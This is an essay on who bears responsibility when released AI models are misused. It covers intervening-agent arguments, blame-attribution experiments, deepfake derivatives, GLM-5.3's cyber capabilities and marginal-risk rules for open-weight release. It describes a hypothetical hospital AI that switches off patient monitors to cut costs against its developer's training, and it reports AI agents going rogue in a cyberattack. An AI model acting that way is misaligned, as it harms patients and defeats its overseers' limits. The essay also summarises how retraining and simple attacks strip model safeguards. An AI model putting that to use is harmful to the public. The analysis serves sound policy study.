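The free-choice argument is strongest in the case of the man who attacks the hospital. He meets every condition that Hart and Honoré or Gewirth set. The release gave him a means of attack but did not pressure him to use it, and he could easily have left the hospital alone. Others can also blame, sue or imprison him. But his choice is no defence for a laboratory whose release was careless because people like him might misuse it.

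A well-meaning developer is a different sort of intervening agent. In one hypothetical case, a company builds a tool on Model A to check prescriptions. It trains the model further on its own data, which inadvertently makes the model less likely to warn about dangerous doses. The company does not retest for this, and a patient receives too much of a drug. The company freely chose to build the tool, but it did not choose to hurt anyone and did not know about the fault, so Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't apply. Gewirth's doesn't apply either, unless the company was reckless.

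American courts have drawn a similar line. In one case, a city left a dangerous excavation open and somebody carelessly forced another person into it. The court treated the city as a cause of the injury. In another case, the hole was equally dangerous, but somebody pushed the victim in on purpose, and the court held that this deliberate wrong broke the chain of causation. The comparison suggests that an upstream developer is more likely to be held responsible when other people make mistakes than when they commit crimes, which makes sense because ordinary mistakes are often easier to predict.

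Much then depends on what Model A's makers told the company. If they knew that further training often weakened the warnings and kept quiet, their silence helps explain the mistake. If they clearly told the company about this and it ignored them, the company acted recklessly, and under Gewirth's principle the makers are no longer responsible. A good warning can shift responsibility because it makes the company's choice an informed one. A sentence buried in a long technical document is much less effective.

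Suppose, finally, that no human chooses the harm. A hospital uses an AI system built on Model A to cut its computing costs. The developer trained the system never to interfere with medical equipment, but the system finds that switching off some patient monitors saves money, and it switches them off. The system may have had enough information about what the monitors do, and it may have planned its actions in detail. Whether it acted freely is much less clear, because the developer's training produced the tendencies that led to the decision, including those the developer did not want.

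On Blomberg's account, an agent is responsible for an act if it controls the act, knows what it is doing, understands the act's moral significance, can feel and understand moral reactions such as guilt, and has values that it did not acquire through manipulation bypassing its reasoning. A present-day AI system might know what it is doing, but it is very doubtful that it can feel moral reactions. The condition about values is hard even to apply, since the system had no values of its own before training. Some of these conditions may not be necessary, so a system that fails one might still be responsible. Even if a system met them all, its developer could still be responsible too, because on Blomberg's view one agent's responsibility does not cancel another's.

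Responsibility also cannot pass to the AI system itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the law treats AI systems as property, so a victim cannot sue them. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several other AI systems, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave only a general and lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. The user and the developer can each point to the system's independence, and the copyright owner may have no one to sue.

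This makes the argument much less appealing, though it doesn't prove that the system isn't free, since some harms may have nobody to answer for them. The argument shifts blame from the laboratory to a better candidate when a human commits the crime, but when an AI system causes the harm, blame would shift to something that cannot pay, apologize or go to prison. Accepting the argument would also reward developers for making systems harder to control.

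Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine the goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then work back to the choices of developers, later modifiers and users. They draw partly on the *innocent-agent doctrine*, under which a person who uses an innocent party to commit a crime counts as having committed it. Kaiserman describes a woman who gives a man a loaded gun and tells him it holds blanks. He fires it to frighten somebody, who dies, and the law can treat her as the killer and him as her instrument. The doctrine fits a user who tricks an AI system into doing harm, but it fits the hospital's developer badly, because the developer was trying to stop the system from doing what it did. Carelessness is a better basis for the developer's responsibility.

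Even if the AI system does not count as an intervening agent, the developer and the hospital may. They, not the researcher who published a network design years earlier, trained the system and decided where to use it, and they could have tested it or kept it away from the monitors. Doubts about the system's freedom therefore count mostly against the people who trained and deployed it, and much less against researchers whose methods it uses.

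### How people divide causality between user, AI and developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five experiments on these questions. Participants recruited online in the UK and the US each read a short story in which hundreds of accounts at a bank are hacked, usually by an AI system after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

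The first study had 50 participants. The second divided about 160 people among three stories, and the fourth, which added a developer, analysed the answers of 159 people in two groups. These are the average ratings for causing the loss:

| Study and story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 42 | 80 | – |
| 2: User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | – |
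| 2: User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| 2: AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | – |
| 4: User orders the hacking, developer ignored its own test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| 4: User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

In the second study, participants saw the user as the main cause when he ordered the crime, although the AI system carried it out. When the system chose the method itself, they saw the system as the main cause. Whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference. People therefore give weight to who made the harmful choice, even when a machine made it. But participants still saw the user as a cause, rating him at about 50 when he had only asked for money or talked about his political ambitions.

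The developer's ratings are harder to reconcile with the free-choice argument. When a malicious user ordered the hacking, participants rated the developer 78 for causality, which was not significantly different from the user's rating. They blamed the user more (88 against 78), but thought the developer could better foresee the outcome (81 against 71). When the AI system chose to hack, they rated the developer 82 for both causality and blame. Adding the developer to that story lowered the user's causality rating from 51 to 38 but did not significantly change the system's.

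In both stories, however, the developer was careless. In one, it found in testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, its tests fell short of the industry's standards. Neither story mentioned anyone further upstream, such as the inventor of the network design. The study shows that people don't excuse a careless developer because a malicious user or an independent AI system was also involved, but not how they would judge a researcher who had done nothing wrong.

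In the story with a malicious user and a developer, participants put the chance that the loss would still have happened at 59 out of 100 without the user, 29 without the developer and 24 without the AI system. They rated the user the biggest cause even though they thought the crime would probably have happened without him. Ordinary judgements of causation, like the sufficient-set test, evidently do not require that someone made a difference to the outcome.

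In the third study, 160 people read stories in which Brown and the AI system swapped roles. When the system told Brown to make money quickly and he decided to hack the bank, he scored 93 for causality and the system 27. In the original roles, the user who asked for money had scored 51. A person's free choice may therefore reduce an earlier party's perceived causality more than a machine's choice does, but the swap changed both parties at once, and participants may have rated the system low because they were reluctant to call a machine the cause of a man's crime, however free they thought he was. When the system explicitly told Brown to hack the bank, its rating rose to 56, so participants did not think his choice eliminated its contribution.

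The last study, with about 160 people, divided the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the system chose to hack, participants gave the tool a causality score of 78, the language model 69 and the user only 25. The user had scored 51 earlier for doing the same thing. Participants could have rated everyone highly, but they seem to have divided causality among them. A story that names every laboratory, dataset and software library behind a system might therefore make each person in it look less important than a shorter story would.

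### Wrongdoing and manipulation in judgements of cause

People may have given the developer high ratings because they disapproved of what it did. Legal realists, a group of American lawyers influential in the early twentieth century, suspected that judges decide who ought to pay and then call that person's act the "proximate cause". A milder possibility is that people first judge whether an act was wrong, which affects whether they see it as a cause, and then who they think should pay. The fourth study fits this pattern, because the developer who tested too little scored far above a user who had only asked for money.

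If wrongdoing does affect these judgements, the ratings are weak evidence of how much a developer contributed. Suppose two laboratories release identical models, one after careful tests and the other after none, and criminals use both models in the same way. People may call the careless laboratory more of a cause, although both models contributed equally to the crimes. Wright wants courts to ask a different, factual question, which in this case is whether proper tests would have revealed the danger and led the careless laboratory to act differently.

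Research on manipulation is relevant to the AI system's own position. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments on how one agent's influence on another changes people's judgements of the second. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he knocks over a table on purpose and kills a man. In a comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills the man to avoid being scalded. The 480 participants in the first experiment rated each party's causal role, free will, moral responsibility and blame on seven-point scales.

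Manipulation lowered people's ratings of the manipulated person's responsibility. The later experiments varied features of the manipulation, such as whether the manipulator foresaw or intended what that person would do. Ratings fell most with *bypassing*, in which the manipulator causes the person's action without engaging their reasoning, as with the drug.

The release of Model A changed what the man who attacked the hospital could do, but not his wishes or reasoning, which is another reason why his choice counts for so much. Training an AI system is more like giving someone the pill, because it shapes what the system tends to pursue. The comparison is imperfect, since the businessman had a mind of his own before he drank the coffee, whereas an AI system gets whatever reasoning it has from training.

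Developers usually do not intend their systems' misbehaviour either. That may matter, because in earlier work by Adam Feltz, cited by Murray and Lombrozo, people excused a man less when a brain tumour had influenced him than when another person had deliberately done so. Accidental flaws in training may be more like the tumour than like deliberate influence. This could help explain why Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI system so highly when it chose to hack the bank, even though somebody else had built it.

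## Released model weights as parts of later misuse

The man who attacked the hospital downloaded the weights of Model A and ran the model on his computer, so the developer's own product wrote the malware. If he had only had a paper on network design, he would have had to build a model first.

A released model can still be hard to run. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide by Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers, who can afford the hardware and expertise. Image generators are much smaller, and many run on an ordinary gaming computer.

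### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download it more than 3 million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI can't recall those copies. Publishing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, unlike keeping them private, and any later fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

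Released model weights, like a published paper, cannot be recalled. But a company can instead *host* its model, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting people send in requests. A host can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer can do none of this and usually doesn't know how they are using the model.

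Safeguards are also weaker once a model can be downloaded. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user running the model privately can omit them. Others are built into the weights by training the model to refuse. Further training can undo these, and Casper and colleagues think that enough of it would undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make removal difficult. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in *MIT Technology Review*, a recent preprint found no current method that withstands every kind of tampering.

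### From base model to harmful image

Image generators provide the best-documented chain from a released model to misuse. Somebody trains a released model, called the *base model*, to draw a particular person, and the resulting derivative produces fake pictures of that person.

Most of these derivatives use a technique called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A network's weights form large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original grid W unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner grids B and A:

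W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction needs only 128,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. People can share the correction file by itself, but it does nothing without the base model, so every picture someone makes with it depends on the base model's weights as well as the correction.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how common deepfake model variants are. They collected the models that users of Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, had tagged "Celebrity", and hand-labelled a separate set of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face. They found almost 35,000 deepfake variants, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 downloads each. In a closer analysis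 of 2,000 deepfake models, 96 percent depicted identifiable women, with no sign of their consent. The women ranged from world-famous figures to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes.

The first two steps in this process are public. The developers announced their base models, which belonged to the Stable Diffusion and Flux families. A variant's page often names the person it depicts, and the site records when it was uploaded and how often people have downloaded it. Hawkins and colleagues worked from this public information and, for ethical reasons, made no pictures themselves. There is little public record of what happens after a download. A download count doesn't show who took the file or whether they used it, and one copy can produce any number of pictures. The figures also exclude variants that people trade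 privately.

The study therefore shows that people used Stable Diffusion and Flux to build deepfake generators, but it shows only that the generators were available and popular. It does not trace any particular picture to a particular file. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself online usually cannot do this either, because anyone running an open model can remove the marks that label its output. But if a stranger built and shared a tool for producing sexual images of her, she may have been wronged before anyone made a picture. That wrong depends only on the first two links, which are both documented.

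More deepfake variants appeared after Flux was released in August 2024. This suggests that the release made some difference, even though Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years. But techniques that need little compute, such as LoRA, were also spreading at about that time, so Flux's share of the increase is unclear.

In May 2025 Civitai promised to remove all deepfakes of real people, including the 35,000 models in the study, according to an update to the Oxford press release *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). Removing the files makes them harder to find, which probably reduces later misuse, but it does not affect copies people already have.

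### Other evidence of misuse

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works to remove such material) and others. Released models were clearly used in this harm, but the finding covers a whole class of tools and does not identify which release was used to make a given image.

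The cited evidence of language model misuse is weaker. People have retrained thousands of open text models to turn off their safeguards, and researchers have found variants trained specifically for malicious tasks. The availability of these models does not by itself show that anyone has used them for fraud or a cyberattack.

Turning off a model's refusals can also serve a lawful purpose. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to contain a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. Closed models had been little help because questions about the attack set off their security filters. Defensive uses like this are easier to document than attacks, because companies that fend off attacks have more reason than criminals to name the tools they used.

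### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety work. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai had trained it for this kind of task. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

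The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems protect only the copies that run with them. Once the weights were public, someone who wanted to misuse the model could run a copy without those systems and would have only its trained refusals to overcome.

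Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's refusals in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They judged that the release had significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders. Earlier in September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

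Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its figures measure only how well the refusals held up against simple attacks. Stronger refusals would have stopped casual misusers, but after release a determined attacker could retrain even a model that passed every one of these tests, so for that attacker the model's capabilities matter more than how often it refuses.

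Tests of that ability gave mixed results. In controlled simulations by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it. Researchers ran both tests, so they show what GLM-5.3 could contribute to an attack rather than actual misuse.

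Z.ai argued in its defence that advanced security tools should be available to small teams and free-software developers, not only to partners chosen by a few companies. *Media Monitor* lists others who defend open models more broadly, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more of them, and Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for them is that they prevent a concentration of power. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that activists need them to resist authoritarian governments. This benefit depends on the same irreversibility that worries critics, because a company can close a dissident's account but a downloaded model keeps working.

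Some defenders also compare open models to Linux, the free operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison works for accidental flaws, since outsiders can examine an open model and publish a corrected version. It is a weaker answer to concerns about misuse, because GLM-5.3 is useful to an attacker when it works well, and an attacker will keep using the old version after a new one is published.

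One podcast host had predicted an "actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A little over a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. A rush of newly disclosed critical vulnerabilities and more reports of hacking followed, in what people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

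Black October is poor evidence that GLM-5.3 was part of any particular attack, since defenders also disclose vulnerabilities and both sides had closed models too. The quiet weeks before it are not much better evidence that GLM-5.3 had done no harm, because a developer receives no record of what a model writes on a private computer. Those weeks do count against the prediction of disaster, because people would notice if public infrastructure failed, whatever tool the attackers had used.

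By November the two companies agreed on more than the dispute suggested. In the framework it co-wrote, Z.ai accepted that developers can't see how people use weights after release, and that a copy with its safeguards removed by one person can reach many others. Anthropic had accepted that released weights benefit defenders. They still disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks, which depends partly on what attackers could already do with other models.

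### When several organisations make mistakes

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Committing to predictions beforehand is useful because after an attack it is easy to find some release that looks like the obvious cause.

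Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can write malware. Someone strips its safeguards and uploads the result to a sharing site, which leaves it up despite complaints. A health ministry ignores a warning about a flaw in hospital software. An unskilled attacker then finds the stripped model on the site and uses it to exploit the flaw. The developer, the site and the ministry each failed to act, but their failures still belong in the sufficient set, as conditions such as "the flaw was unrepaired".

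Each mistake made a difference if a proper test would have stopped the release, the attacker could not have found the stripped model anywhere else, and a repair would have blocked the attack. In that case, none of the three organisations can say that the harm would have happened anyway, as whoever lit one of the two house fires can. Each can truthfully say that the attack would have failed if one of the others had done its job, but this doesn't excuse any of them, because it is equally true of all three.

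If a second site also hosted the stripped model and the attacker would have found it there, the first site's failure made no difference, although it was still part of the attack because he used that first site's copy. The developer's and the ministry's mistakes made as much difference as before.

The order of the mistakes also matters, because the site and the ministry could have limited the damage after the release, but neither could have undone it. This is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats what developers do before releasing weights as especially important. Many experts favour *staged release*, in which a developer starts with restricted access and widens it as evidence of safety grows. Z.ai's two weeks with selected partners were a short version of this.

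### One base model and its derivatives

Suppose Model A has 5,000 derivatives and a criminal uses one of them to cause harm. Model A and that derivative are both parts of the harm. The other 4,999 are not, because the criminal did not use them. Model A is likely to be part of many more harms than any single derivative, but that does not make it a larger part of each one.

Model A contributes different things to different derivatives. In the hospital attack, the attacker removed the safeguards and added nothing, so the ability to write malware came from Model A's makers. In a deepfake variant, the base model supplies the ability to draw a convincing human being, and the later training supplies the face. The deepfake requires both, so neither is superfluous.

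The case is harder when a derivative's harmful ability came entirely from later training. Suppose Model A's makers removed everything about computer security from its training text, so it cannot write malware. A criminal gang trains it further on a large private collection of malicious code and uses the result to attack a hospital. The makers could say that the gang added everything that made the model dangerous.

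Model A counts as a non-superfluous part of the attack if the gang's data, computers and skill would not have been enough without it. They almost certainly would not have been, because the gang would also have had to teach an untrained network language and ordinary programming, which takes far more text and computing power than they had. Model A therefore counts, even though it lacked the ability that did the damage. The gang might have started from Model B instead, but that affects only whether Model A made a difference.

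Model A's share may be small, however. Suppose, on Beebee and Kaiserman's measure, that releasing this harmless version of Model A gave an attack a probability of only 0.05, and that the figures for the gang's training and its decision to attack are 0.6 each. Model A's share is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 0.04. If Model A had already been able to write malware, the figure for its release would have been higher than 0.05, and its share would have been larger.

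Developers have some control over how much their released models can contribute to misuse. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering the training text greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear how well filtering can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. If someone uses that skill in an attack, Z.ai will have supplied the specific ability the attack needed, as well as the general abilities it depends on.

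A base model can also be entirely unnecessary to the misuse. If a gang had enough data and computing power that the same training would have worked on an untrained network, it did not need Model A's weights, even though its file began as a copy of them. Such cases are probably rare, because people start from someone else's weights mainly to avoid paying for that much training.

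## Judging a release by the risk it adds to existing models

Whether Z.ai was wrong to publish GLM-5.3 depends partly on what attackers could already do without it. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other means. If a search engine or a rival's model would have given a criminal the same help, the release adds almost no marginal risk. Its defenders say nobody should blame it for harm that would have happened anyway.

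Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (Some of them had recommended considering marginal risk in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).) They thought studies of open models often described a danger without showing that the models had increased it. For example, an open language model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but people could also find such information on the internet.

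Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Nearly three years later, Tse and colleagues noted that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with what was already available.

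Some releases fail this test. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the added risk considerable for faked sexual images. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open models let non-experts make them of a particular person. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, long before GLM-5.3, and might well be different today.

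Judging a release by its marginal risk means estimating in advance how much difference it would make to the chance of a harm. If Model B is already public and would serve attackers just as well, releasing Model A passes this test, even though Model A will still be part of any attack that uses it.

The non-superfluous-part test shows whether a release contributed to a harm. The marginal-risk test helps to show whether releasing the model was wrong, given what its makers could know. It isn't enough on its own because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not weigh risks against benefits and leaves out unforeseen risks. Neither test shows who owes the victims an answer or a remedy.

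The estimate of added risk depends heavily on which existing models the analyst includes. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. An open model that only matches a closed one may add a lot of risk if the closed model's safeguards work well.

### Ten small releases

Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1 percent a year before any capable open model exists. Ten developers then release models, each slightly more capable than the last, and each release raises the yearly chance by half a percentage point. Under a common rule, a developer may release any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the risk from existing models.

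| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Points added to existing risk | Points above the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tenth | 6% | 0.5 | 5 |

All ten releases pass when each is judged by the risk it adds to existing models, although together they raise the annual chance of an attack from 1 percent to 6 percent. Over a decade, that raises the chance of at least one attack from about 10 percent to about 46 percent.

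The rule stops nothing because its baseline moves. Once a model is public, the risk it added becomes part of the existing risk for the next developer's comparison. If R(S) is the yearly chance of an attack when the set of models S is available, the rule limits

R(S and the new model) − R(S),

and S grows with every release. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that developers can also pass by taking smaller steps. A model that adds 1.5 points fails, but three successive versions that add half a point each all pass.

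A *fixed baseline* replaces the second term with R(S₀), where S₀ is the technology available at a chosen date. If the baseline stays at the original 1 percent, the same one-point limit allows the first two releases and blocks the third. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline without modern AI "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous models already available "post-AI". Its review of company policies found that developers did not consistently specify which they used.

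*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. Such comparisons work better in industries like transport than for open models, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while earlier open models remain available after a new one is released.

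A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. If one developer ignores the rule and raises the yearly chance to 4 percent, another developer's model would fail even if it added no further risk, because the total is already too high. Blocking that model would deprive people of its benefits without making anyone safer. It also gets harder to estimate what attackers could do without AI the longer AI has been in use.

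*Joint assessment* instead compares a group of releases with what would happen if none of them came out. This matters most when the models are substitutes for each other. Suppose ten equivalent models come out on the same day, and any one of them alone would raise the yearly chance of harm from 1 to 6 percent. Each developer, like someone who lit one of the two house fires, adds no risk given what the others did, but together they add five percentage points.

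A reader of *Marginal risk is BS* gives a less extreme example. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and whoever gets there first has a 90 percent chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.893.

With only two developers, it would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or 0.864. Each of the three developers therefore adds less than 3 percentage points given the other two, although together they add 89.

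### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

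They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 only once, by a single point, but it was generally the strongest open model. In outside tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. The hacking version improved little and remained behind o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any attacks on simulated networks.

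According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether malicious retraining could bring gpt-oss up to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI concluded that retraining could not do this. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

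That second finding applied to gpt-oss before the malicious retraining, but the retrained version usually did better than the other open models. OpenAI did not retrain its rivals' models similarly, so this lead probably exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate was noisy and that test scores leave out things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to retrain. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but did not substantially advance the frontier.

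They also warned that a series of open releases could add up to a dangerous level of risk even if no single release added much, so developers should consider the total risk too. OpenAI's first question covered total risk, because its answer did not depend on what rivals had released.

Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on a moving target and on the company's own framework, with no external oversight. The later releases give OpenAI some support, since withholding gpt-oss would probably not have kept such capabilities from the public for long. But the baseline also moved quickly, so a developer repeating OpenAI's comparison that autumn would have had to include gpt-oss and the new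 Chinese models as existing models.

### Company rules about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen AI organisations had published safety frameworks setting out how they would handle severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

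Meta's policy came closest to the but-for test. A model reached Meta's "critical" level only if a particular threat would not occur without that model. If two companies had equivalent models, both models could therefore stay below this level, because the threat could occur with either one. Google DeepMind allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection. Microsoft and Amazon considered what a model added to available tools, and Microsoft expressly included open-weight models among those tools.

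OpenAI's rule, in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, had more conditions. If a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own safeguards only after rigorously confirming that this had happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

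Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Under the policy that replaced this one in February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular reports on both overall and marginal risk, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Reporting both is an improvement, because the overall risk can be large even when the marginal risk is small. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

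Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply rules like these reliably. A company may not know how capable a rival's model is or what safeguards protect it. Even if it does, lowering its own safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by using both. Accidental harm can increase even when those conditions hold, because more people will receive dangerous health advice if two chatbots give it instead of one.

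OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival offers only limited protection. If the least careful company keeps lowering its safeguards, the others can keep lowering theirs too while remaining slightly safer.

### Greenblatt's case for counting only what changes

The best defence of the marginal-risk test is that a decision to release or withhold a model cannot change what would happen either way. If criminals will have an equally useful model whatever a laboratory does, withholding another one deprives honest users of its benefits and protects nobody. A laboratory should therefore compare the added harm of a release with its added benefits.

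In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such pandemics by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a larger increase or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain.

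At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights would be that large. But open models also help researchers outside AI companies study safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 percent and thinks reducing this risk probably outweighs the deaths.

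The argument works because the later risk is so large. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of people, or about 1.6 billion. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would prevent as many deaths as a year of open release is expected to cause. But an equally small increase would double the deaths expected from the release, and Greenblatt accepts that open models could increase the danger by helping outsiders make AI more capable. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the conclusion depends mainly on judgement about which is larger.

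Greenblatt does not advocate releasing such models, because the deaths are much more certain than the benefits. But Greenblatt thinks people mainly worried about a takeover should not campaign against their release. The balance would probably change once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

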